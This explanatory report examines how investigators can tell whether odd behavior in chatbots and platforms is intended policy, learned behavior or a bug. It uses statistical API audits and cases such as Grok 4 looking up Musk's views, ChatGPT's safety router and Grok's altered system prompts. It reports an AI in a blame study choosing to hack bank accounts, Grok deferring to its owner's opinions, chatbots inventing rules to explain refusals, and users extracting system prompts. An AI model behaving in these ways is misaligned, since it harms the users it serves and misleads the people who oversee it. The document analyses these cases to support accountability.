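Rosset (2008) argued in *It's no accident* that people automatically take behavior to be intentional and need further thought to see it as an accident. In one of three studies, participants read 12 sentences. Some judged whether the behavior described was intentional, and others judged whether it was pleasant. Those who judged intention later remembered more of the sentences about unintentional behavior, perhaps because overriding a first impression took effort. Rosset also found that people called more behavior intentional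 when they had to answer quickly.

Later results are mixed. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) found no effect of time pressure, while Eisenkoeck (2019) replicated the original effect. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (2024), Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore showed 42 people 24 videos of a finger pressing a key. They told participants that in each video either the person had pressed the key or a hidden mechanism had pulled the finger down. Every video showed the same movement, caused by the mechanism, but participants called it intentional 62.5% of the time. Remembering a string of digits while watching made no difference, either in this experiment or in an online version with 323 people. Participants still leaned toward intention, but the lack of a difference counts against Rosset's explanation, which predicts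 more judgments of intention when people have less attention to spare.

The lean toward "intentional" may not be a mistake. Most finger movements are deliberate, so it is a sensible guess when the video gives no clue. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, also found that the bias applies mainly to simple, concrete behavior. For more abstract actions, people consider what the person knew and wanted. Releasing a product is an abstract action, and none of these experiments involved a company's software. The experiments are a reason for an investigator to check whether the prior for policy is too high, but they don't show how much to lower it.

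By contrast, the popular maxim known as Hanlon's razor is not to blame malice for anything that stupidity can adequately explain. This is often a reasonable starting assumption, since complex software has many bugs and few companies set out to hurt their customers. But malice is seldom the only alternative to a mistake. For example, a company that shortens its chatbot's answers to save computing power may be neither malicious nor stupid. Someone who rules out malice and concludes that the short answers are a bug has overlooked the most likely explanation, which is that the company shortened them on purpose.

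Hanlon's razor also misleads when repeated errors all favor the same party. If an AI company's billing system keeps miscounting usage, an investigator might start with a 95% probability that the errors are honest and a 5% probability that the company has a policy of overcharging. Suppose honest errors would favor the company half the time, and errors caused by the policy would always favor it. If five independent errors all favor the company, the probability of a policy rises to 63%, and after ten it rises to 98%.

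Honest errors may not be so evenly balanced, though. Customers report overcharges but may keep quiet about undercharges, and staff may hurry to fix the bugs that cost the company money. If 80% of the honest errors that come to light favor the company, ten errors in a row in its favor raise the probability of a policy to only 33%. The investigator therefore needs a list of all the billing errors, including those in customers' favor. Someone may also have noticed an accidental bug and decided to leave it in place.

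### Dividing blame among the AI, its developer and its user

People judging an AI failure also have to decide whose conduct to examine. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when explaining who was responsible for an error.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with variations on one story, in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, the user in the story asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose the hacking itself. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The standardized effect size was 0.66, so the average gap was about two-thirds of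 the standard deviation of the gaps. In the second experiment, the user explicitly asked for the hacking, and participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47, with an effect size of 0.96.

The fourth experiment added a developer, in two versions of the story with about 80 participants each.

| Version of the story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for hacking; developer's tests revealed the danger, but it released the AI to beat competitors | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
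| User asks only for money; developer did not test security adequately | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

Participants rated the developer who had seen the test results as better able to foresee the harm than the developer who had skipped adequate tests (81 against 62). Yet they blamed the two about equally, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance (effect size 0.15). People might care little whether a company knew about a danger or failed to look for it, but the experiment can't establish this because the two versions also differ in what the user asked for. A user who deliberately ordered a crime may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer who knew. A better test would change only what the developer knew.

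Adding parties to the story also changed the ratings. In the version where the user asked only for money, adding a developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, while the AI's did not change significantly. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame then fell to 28, although the user's request was the same. A company's technical account of a failure might therefore shift blame even if it contains no new facts about anyone's conduct.

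Wording has a weaker effect. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. One version described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error", and the other as a tool. Overall, students rated the company's responsibility at about 70 out of 100, the AI's at 49 and the patients' at 42. Students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version. Petersen and Almor also report that this version reduced the company's responsibility, but the evidence is weak, because the company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72 against 69) and the reduction appears only in a statistical model that takes experience into account.

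People also tend to hold an AI more responsible when it does more of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave each of 300 adults one of three stories about a bad legal decision. When the AI only organized documents, participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 out of 7 on average and the AI's at 2.0. When the AI did most of the analysis, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.8. The reviewer in that story also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene, so AI involvement alone may not explain the shift. Liu and Li did not ask about the developer's responsibility.

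An AI system can't pay damages, so a court has to assign its share of the blame to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets that share by asking 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each juror divided fault for two accidents among the victim, the user, the AI and the company deploying it. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

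Three jurors at first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which lowered the company's share. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user, but this includes jurors who only rescaled the shares. In 27% of cases, the victim or the user got more than rescaling would explain.

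### Denials and imagined changes

In many disputes about intent, the company that denies the accusation also holds the records that could test it. Social media users have long complained of *shadowbanning*, in which a platform secretly shows someone's posts to fewer people. In 2020, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* points out that users often can't tell whether a platform has suppressed their posts or the posts are just unpopular.

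People assume that a platform knows its own algorithms best, so its denial in these disputes can make users doubt what they have learned from experience and can discredit sound criticism. Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls this "black box gaslighting".

A platform that denies shadowbanning may be telling the truth in a narrow sense while still doing what users mean by the word. According to the media-law blog Inforrm (2022), platforms that deny it typically rely on the word's original meaning from 2001, and they have explained users' reports as glitches, dull content or chance. Yet most will admit to reducing the visibility of some posts. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, notes that YouTube and Facebook have been the most open about this and call it a policy on "borderline content".

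Users can also see a change where there is none. The University of Michigan's *shadowbanning some marginalized social media users believe their content is suppressed* (2024) describes surveys and interviews in which many people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them thought worse of it and felt frustrated, whether or not it had done anything. In the finger experiment, participants expected two kinds of movement and sorted identical videos into two groups. Only two people were excluded from the results for noticing that the videos were all the same.

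Chance can create a similar impression with a chatbot. Suppose a model fails at one task in ten, and a million people each give it ten tasks a day. If the failures are independent, about 7% of these people, or 70,000, will see three or more failures on any given day. Even if the model hadn't changed, many of them could sincerely post that it had suddenly got worse, and they would find thousands of others who agreed.

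It is hard to document a clear case of users imagining a change, because proving that nothing changed would take a complete record of the deployed system. Usually only the company has that record, so users who doubt its denial that anything changed have little reason to be reassured. Users who saved dated answers to a fixed set of prompts can run the prompts again and compare the failure rates instead of relying on memory.

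## Testing a live system from outside

An investigator has to establish that a system changed before asking why. The simplest way is to send the same prompts on different dates and compare the answers. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this in 2023 with the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The answers had changed, but the results didn't prove that GPT-4 had got worse, although many readers thought they did.

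One test of GPT-4 asked whether a number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined it in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Both were apparently guessing, and the June version scored worse because the correct answer was always "prime". The decline disappeared when the test used 500 composite numbers instead.

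In another test, the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, according to the software company Nanonets. But a correct program won't run if the model puts a sentence of explanation in front of it, so the drop could as easily come from a change in how the model presents code as from a loss of coding ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, meaning what it can do when given a suitable prompt. Its behavior had changed, so some prompts needed rewording. This distinction helps narrow the cause. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for a routine update, while later, cheaper training can change behavior. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, either kind of change can break software built around the old behavior. To help tell them apart, a good set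 of test prompts includes questions with opposite right answers and several wordings of each, and the investigator keeps the full answers as well as the scores.

### Separating a change from chance

Most chatbots give different answers to the same prompt because the serving software picks tokens at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature favors the highest-scoring token more strongly. At temperature zero, the software always picks that token.

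Answers can vary even at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that servers process requests in batches and that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different graphics chips. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. A single changed answer is therefore not proof that the system has changed.

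A tester can check whether a system has changed between two dates by collecting several answers to each prompt on each date, with the first set as a baseline. A *two-sample test* then shows whether answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date do. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the similarity of two answers by lining them up and counting the positions where they match. Their statistic adds together the average similarity within each sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.

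With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers from the one produced by Meta's released weights.

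The test can detect a change even when its prompts are about a different subject. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, the test detected the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. This makes changes easier to detect, but it also means that a change in answers about history doesn't show that anyone meant to alter them.

Chauvin and colleagues made such monitoring much cheaper by using token probabilities, which some providers return along with the text. They send a one-letter prompt, "x", and ask for a single token. For each token that appears in the results, they average the logarithm of its probability over the first sample and over the second. The test statistic is the average gap between the two:

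S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. As an example with invented figures, suppose an investigator sends four requests on Monday and four on Friday, and each request returns log-probabilities for two tokens.

| | Monday's requests | Average | Friday's requests | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.61, −0.59, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.605 | 0.10 |
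| Token B | −1.21, −1.19, −1.18, −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.06, −1.02 | −1.04 | 0.16 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.16, or 0.13. To find out whether that is surprising, the investigator pools the eight requests and calculates S for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four. If nothing changed between Monday and Friday, the day labels are arbitrary, and the real division is no more likely than any other to give the largest gap. Only the real division and its mirror image reach 0.13, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With three requests a day, there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could never fall below 0.10.

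The calculation assumes the requests are independent. If all of Friday's requests happened to reach a different kind of chip, the test would detect the effect of the chip. Spreading the requests over each day makes this less likely.

Repeated testing needs a stricter threshold. An investigator who tested an unchanged endpoint every hour at the 0.05 level would get a false alarm slightly more than once a day on average. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly over more than four months and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

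The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, though the form of a change occasionally gives a clue. On one endpoint, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, so Chauvin and colleagues suspected a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned token probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that uses the variation in output at temperature zero. The test relies on prompts for which the model's top two tokens are so nearly tied that it sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a very small change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. Five such prompts, sent three times each, are enough for a check, and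 checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog explained one of these changes. On January 29, the provider began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. The test could detect the change, but the changelog was needed to establish that the company had made it deliberately.

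### Substituted models and honest differences

A provider can save money by quietly answering some requests with a model that is cheaper to run than the one it advertises. Outsiders can test for this if the advertised model has open weights, because they can run their own copy for comparison. But honest providers also choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts, and apply penalties for repetition, usually without documenting any of this.

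*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for those differences. The auditor collects the provider's answers and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each one is. The auditor then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, because an honest setting usually shifts all the answers together. Answers from a substitute model tend to remain individually improbable at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more improbable than expected at the fitted temperature, and compares that count with results from the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

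On 26 endpoints with no substitution, the test gave a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution in 13 of 16 trials where a tenth of the answers came from another model. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings, the chance was zero when it supplied a tenth of the answers and 7% when it supplied a quarter. A provider that passes may therefore still be serving a model closely related to the advertised one.

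The developer's own service for the advertised model penalizes repetition. The service passed the audit only because the list of honest configurations included such penalties. An auditor who left them out could have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model.

These checks need a local copy of the model, so they don't work for models such as GPT or Claude, whose weights are private. Outsiders can only compare such a model's answers with its earlier ones, or compare the answers it gives through different access routes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further check for providers willing to cooperate. The provider and the auditor share the random seed used to choose tokens, so the auditor can compare individual tokens instead of whole distributions.

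### Narrowing the cause by comparison

Once an investigator knows that something changed, the next step is to find where the change appears and where it doesn't. This helps locate the cause because each component serves only some users, products and topics. During the Claude Code complaints, for example, Anthropic's API was unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the product around the models. The table shows the pattern each cause usually produces.

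| Comparison | Intended policy | Learned behavior | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier against later | Starts on a chosen date; can end within hours | Starts with a new model version and lasts until the next | Starts with an update or outage; ends with a fix |
| App against API | Often only in the app, with its own prompt, filters and router | In both, if the model is the same, though the app's prompt may hide it | Only in products that use the faulty code |
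| One host against another, same open weights | Only at hosts that adopted the policy | At every host that runs the weights faithfully | Only at hosts with the faulty software or chips |
| One account or region against another | Follows a rule, such as age, country or subscription | The same for everyone, once memory and settings match | Patchy; follows servers, app versions or hidden settings |
| One topic against matched topics | Only on topics the rule covers | Spreads to related topics and varies with wording | Usually affects unrelated topics too, unless a topic filter is faulty |

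These tendencies all have exceptions. A policy that a company introduces gradually will affect some accounts and not others, just as a bug would. If the company trains a policy into the weights, it will look like learned behavior in every row. Several rows that agree are much better evidence than one, provided the investigator changes one thing at a time. For instance, comparing the app with the API means little if the app has stored memories of the user and the API has none.

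Comparisons between topics or political sides are especially easy to get wrong. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok was giving one side of a political topic less reach. They followed 2,753 videos from 67 accounts in April 2026 and recorded their views every hour. The gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ when they counted every hourly reading separately, but 0.81 when they counted each account once.

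The first figure is misleading because hourly readings of one video are nearly copies of each other. Ibrahim and Girmay confirmed this by assigning accounts to sides at random, which removes any real effect of politics. Analyzing hourly readings still produced a "significant" gap 95% of the time, while analyzing by account produced one about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions, as the pro-Palestinian accounts had 3.6 times as many followers at the median and posted mostly in Arabic. With so few accounts, the study could rule out only fairly large differences in reach, so TikTok may still have applied a small penalty.

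The same mistake is easy to make with a chatbot. Asking it one question about a miners' strike a thousand times measures its response to that question very precisely, but shows little about how it responds to questions about strikes in general. An investigator who suspects a bias needs many different questions about strikes and a matching set about comparable disputes, and should use the number of questions as the sample size rather than the number of answers.

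### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. Musk owns xAI, so an obvious suspicion was that Grok had been instructed to follow his views. Earlier that year, xAI had blamed employees for unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt.

Willison (2025, *Grok*) bought a subscription to Grok and asked it for a one-word answer to which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user reported that the same question led Grok to search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, instead of "you", Grok produced a long table of arguments from both sides despite the one-word limit.

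A fixed rule about the topic would probably have applied to both wordings, so these differences are evidence against one. They are consistent with the model treating a request for its own opinion as a question about Grok, xAI and Musk. Grok also readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and that the searches were probably unintended.

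Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

xAI's agreement with Willison adds only limited support, because he had already published his guess and the company had good reason to prefer it. The fix doesn't identify the cause either, since an instruction can suppress a habit that came from training. Still, the variation between runs, the effect of the wording and the absence of Musk from the prompt all suggest that learned behavior is the most likely cause, and access to live search let it take this form. Outside tests can't rule out that someone at xAI deliberately trained the model to defer to the company.

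### ChatGPT's switch between models

In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's account, dates the discovery to September 27 and attributes it to telemetry, the technical data that passes between the app and OpenAI's servers. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

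These users could see from telemetry which model had produced an answer, which they could not learn from samples of text. OpenAI confirmed the switching almost at once. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the company was testing a safety routing system.

Before the discovery, on September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had also announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The cause was therefore an intended policy, implemented by the router. Users still had reason to complain about the disclosure. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", but Turley's description covered sensitive and emotional conversations more broadly.

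OpenAI's confirmation did not settle the motive for everyone. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) insisted that the company was rerouting prompts only to save resources. Users could test part of this by sending matched pairs of emotional and neutral messages at busy and quiet times and noting which model answered. If the router routed messages only by their content, neutral ones would stay with GPT-4o even at busy times. If many of them moved to another model when demand was high, saving resources would become a more plausible motive. If a few neutral messages moved at any hour, classification errors would be the more likely cause.

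### Engagement with Musk's posts on X

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on July 13, 2024. Soon afterward, posts from Musk's account on X, the social network he owns, began to attract much more attention. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures between January and October 2024.

| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for the other accounts |
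|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how Graham and Andrejevic first looked for the date of any lasting change by keeping a running total of each day's deviation from the average, a technique called CUSUM. A lasting rise changes the direction of the total. They then used *difference-in-differences*, which treats the change in the other accounts as an estimate of how Musk's account would have changed anyway, so any gain beyond that needs another explanation.

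X may have changed its ranking software to favor its owner, but July 13 was also the day someone tried to assassinate Trump. A blog commentary, *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, objects that the paper never mentions the attempt. Millions of people may have turned to X for news and found Musk's endorsement at the center of the story. Difference-in-differences removes the effects of events that affect all accounts equally, but this one probably affected Musk's account more than the others.

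The comparison between parties also has problems, since it covers ten accounts, and the Democrats are all politicians or party leaders while the Republicans are commentators and Donald Trump Jr. After the break, the Republican accounts gained views relative to the Democratic ones, but reposts did not differ significantly between the parties.

X's published code could not answer the question. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Musk had promised updates to the recommendation algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, with substantial improvements appearing in the public repository. The blog commentary found no public changes since July 2023. If X's ranking does change that often, a coincidence with one date is also weaker evidence, because almost any date falls close to an update.

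Musk's history makes it more plausible that any boost was deliberate policy. Graham and Andrejevic cite reports that in 2023 Musk had about 80 engineers work on increasing the reach of his posts, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl did better than his. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that, shortly before Twitter became X, accounts that Musk had interacted with gained considerably more exposure in its algorithmic feed. But the reports about the engineers concern an earlier episode, and the added exposure could have resulted from a ranking formula that nobody wrote with Musk in mind.

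The July 2024 data show a real change in engagement, but not that X's software changed, let alone that anyone ordered it to be changed. To tell whether the platform or its audience caused the shift, researchers would need to compare users with the algorithmic feed to similar users with a chronological one, or see X's own records of how it ranked the posts.

### TikTok after its change of owners

TikTok's US business passed to a group of mostly American investors on January 22, 2026, including Oracle, which is run by Trump's ally Larry Ellison. Within days, users accused the app of suppressing videos about immigration raids and about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data center on January 25. According to the Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026), the company said the resulting faults made some creators see zero views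 on videos that people had watched.

Political censorship should affect only political posts, while a power failure should also affect posts about other topics, such as recipes. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics tracked public posts that mentioned political keywords such as "ice", "trump" or "epstein", along with posts that mentioned "recipe" or "oscar". The number of posts on all these topics fell almost to zero on January 25 and then recovered, as did total views.

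That is good evidence that the outage caused the sudden drop, but it doesn't rule out suppression on a smaller scale. Posts critical of Trump and posts supporting him both contain the word "trump", so suppressing only the critical posts might have barely changed the totals. The academics also couldn't see private messages, where a different problem had appeared.

Some TikTok users could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages and got a notice that it might violate the platform's guidelines. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that tests by the broadcaster NPR confirmed the problem on some accounts but not others. TikTok said it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause.

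A power failure is a much weaker explanation for the blocked messages. Losing power doesn't normally make servers block one surname and display a notice about guidelines, so a moderation filter was probably involved. The filter may have misclassified the name, or applied a rule that someone had added to only part of the system. The patchy blocking could have come from a bug, a rule that was being introduced gradually, or one that had been only partly withdrawn. TikTok's explanation may still be correct for the missing views.

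TikTok also said it had not changed its algorithm since the sale. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight academics, told NPR that "we can't verify it", according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). A sudden end to all political content would be visible from outside, but subtle changes to recommendations would be nearly impossible to detect without more data. Ibrahim and Girmay's study compared accounts on opposite sides, but it began in March or later and has no data from before the sale, so it can't show whether the algorithm changed.

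### Asking the chatbot

Users often ask a chatbot why it misbehaved. The reply is weak evidence, though it is usually fluent and sometimes sounds like a confession. The model generates it like any other text, from its weights and its input. Unless someone includes the information in that input, the model has no record of which router chose it, whether serving software adjusted its scores, or whether a graphics chip made an error. It can give a plausible explanation whichever of these occurred.

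A model with a search tool may also repeat what other people have written about it. In July 2025, some users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as the answer. xAI then added an instruction for Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity, behavior or preferences and to rely on its "own knowledge and values" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

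That repair made Grok's answers about itself less embarrassing, but not necessarily more accurate. xAI had also told Grok that its responses must come from independent analysis, not from Musk's stated beliefs. If a user now asks Grok whether it follows Musk, a denial is weak evidence because it may only reflect that instruction.

Some information from a chatbot is more useful. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. That answer can be reliable if OpenAI's software supplies the name, and users can check it against telemetry. Grok's display showed the searches it had run as well as its written reasoning. The search for Musk's posts was an action that other users could look for in their own tests, but Grok's explanation for it was more generated text.

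A chatbot's explanation can still suggest what to test. If an assistant says it refused because of a rule about elections, the investigator can ask matched questions about elections and other contests. Each question should be asked in both the app and the API, in a new conversation with memory off. If the refusals don't follow the supposed rule, the assistant probably invented it. If they do, the rule might be real, or the model might have learned a habit that resembles one.

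## Published, leaked and recovered instructions

When a chatbot claims to be following a rule, the best check is to find the written rule. A written instruction can show that somebody specified the behavior, which outputs alone can't show. It doesn't show who wrote the instruction, whether anyone in charge approved it, or whether it caused the behavior.

An instruction that forbids something odd is direct evidence of a policy and indirect evidence that the model used to do it. Developers often add a line to the system prompt because the model has learned an unwanted habit, as OpenAI did when it told its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Drew Breunig found many such "hotfixes" in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt.

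### Five kinds of document

| Document | What it can show | How to authenticate it |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | The standing instructions a developer says it uses | The source is clear; compare the text with what users extract from the live product |
| Extracted system prompt | The instructions in use at a particular moment | Extract it again in new conversations with web search off, or get the developer to confirm it |
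| Behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | How the developer wants its models to behave in general | The source is clear; find the version in force on the day |
| Internal policy paper | What staff had permission to build or train | Get the developer, or people who worked with the paper, to confirm it |
| Change history | Which words changed, and when | Compare its dates with independent copies and with changes in behavior |

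Investigators often rely on extracted prompts because few developers publish theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, credits only Anthropic and xAI with doing so.

Extracted prompts are the hardest to authenticate, since a model can make one up. One test is to ask several times, because a real prompt should come back in nearly the same words and an invented one usually won't. This test can fail if the model is repeating a prompt it found elsewhere. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, at first treated this as deliberate secrecy, then added that the website might be failing to display the tags in the prompt. Another user got some text by asking for the tags in a different format, but Heavy may have searched the web, found the prompt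 for ordinary Grok 4 and repeated that. Willison concluded that nobody could tell for sure.

Instructions that leak through a company's software are more reliable than instructions repeated by the model. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website exposed the instructions for several characters, one of which told the model to be "a crazy conspiracist". Because these instructions came from the website and not from the model's answers, there was little risk that the model had invented them.

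Users can occasionally recover instructions that are not in the prompt. In 2025, Richard Weiss extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Claude 4.5 Opus. It described the character Anthropic wanted the model to have, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had used the document in training, which encoded it in the model's weights. Reading the published system prompt would not have revealed this policy.

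Anyone who creates a change history with git, the standard software, can choose its dates. Willison (2026) had Claude Code turn Anthropic's page of past prompts into a git history so that the changes were easier to browse, and he said openly that the dates were "fake". An investigator should look for an independent copy, such as a web archive, before relying on a date.

It can be unclear whether a statement comes from a company or from its model. xAI posted its explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts from Grok's account on X, where the model also replies to users. In January 2026, people quoted an apology by Grok for making sexualized images of children. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reports that Grok had generated the apology at a user's request and that xAI itself had said nothing.

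### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, a user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced them. The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the line was real and said the company had removed it once people pointed it out. Since the users and the company agree, there is no serious doubt that the instruction was in force that month.

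All the information about who made the change comes from xAI. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Babuschkin as saying that an employee made it without asking anyone. He added that this person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that "Elon was not involved at any point". According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. A reviewer may have read it and seen no problem, or nobody may have read it, and the internal approval record would show which.

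Grok's prompt soon contained another line that spared Musk and Trump embarrassment. Grok had told some users that the two men deserved the death penalty. Futurism's *Get Grokked* reported that after xAI patched this, the prompt included an instruction to reply that an AI was not allowed to make that choice. xAI treated this line as an ordinary fix but disowned the one about misinformation. An outsider could not have told from the wording alone which line xAI endorsed.

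The second episode began on May 14, 2025, when Grok started answering questions about baseball salaries and HBO's name with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. CNBC reproduced the behavior, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Late the next day, xAI said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed xAI's review process. VentureBeat printed the full statement and noted that xAI did not name anyone or explain exactly what had changed.

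The behavior is well documented, but the instruction is less well documented than the one in February. The main evidence for the instruction is xAI's admission, which is supported by how suddenly the answers began. Grok produced a purported copy of the altered text for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer warned against trusting it. xAI is the only source for the exact time of the change and for the claim that it bypassed review.

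xAI did not say who was responsible. Some later accounts have the company blaming a "rogue employee", but in VentureBeat's report that phrase comes from one of Grok's replies to users, not from xAI's statement. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* suspected Musk. The day before, Musk had shared a post about murdered white farmers, and Grok had contradicted it when users asked. Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof and that staff might have acted on their own in Musk's favor. xAI's statement is compatible with both possibilities.

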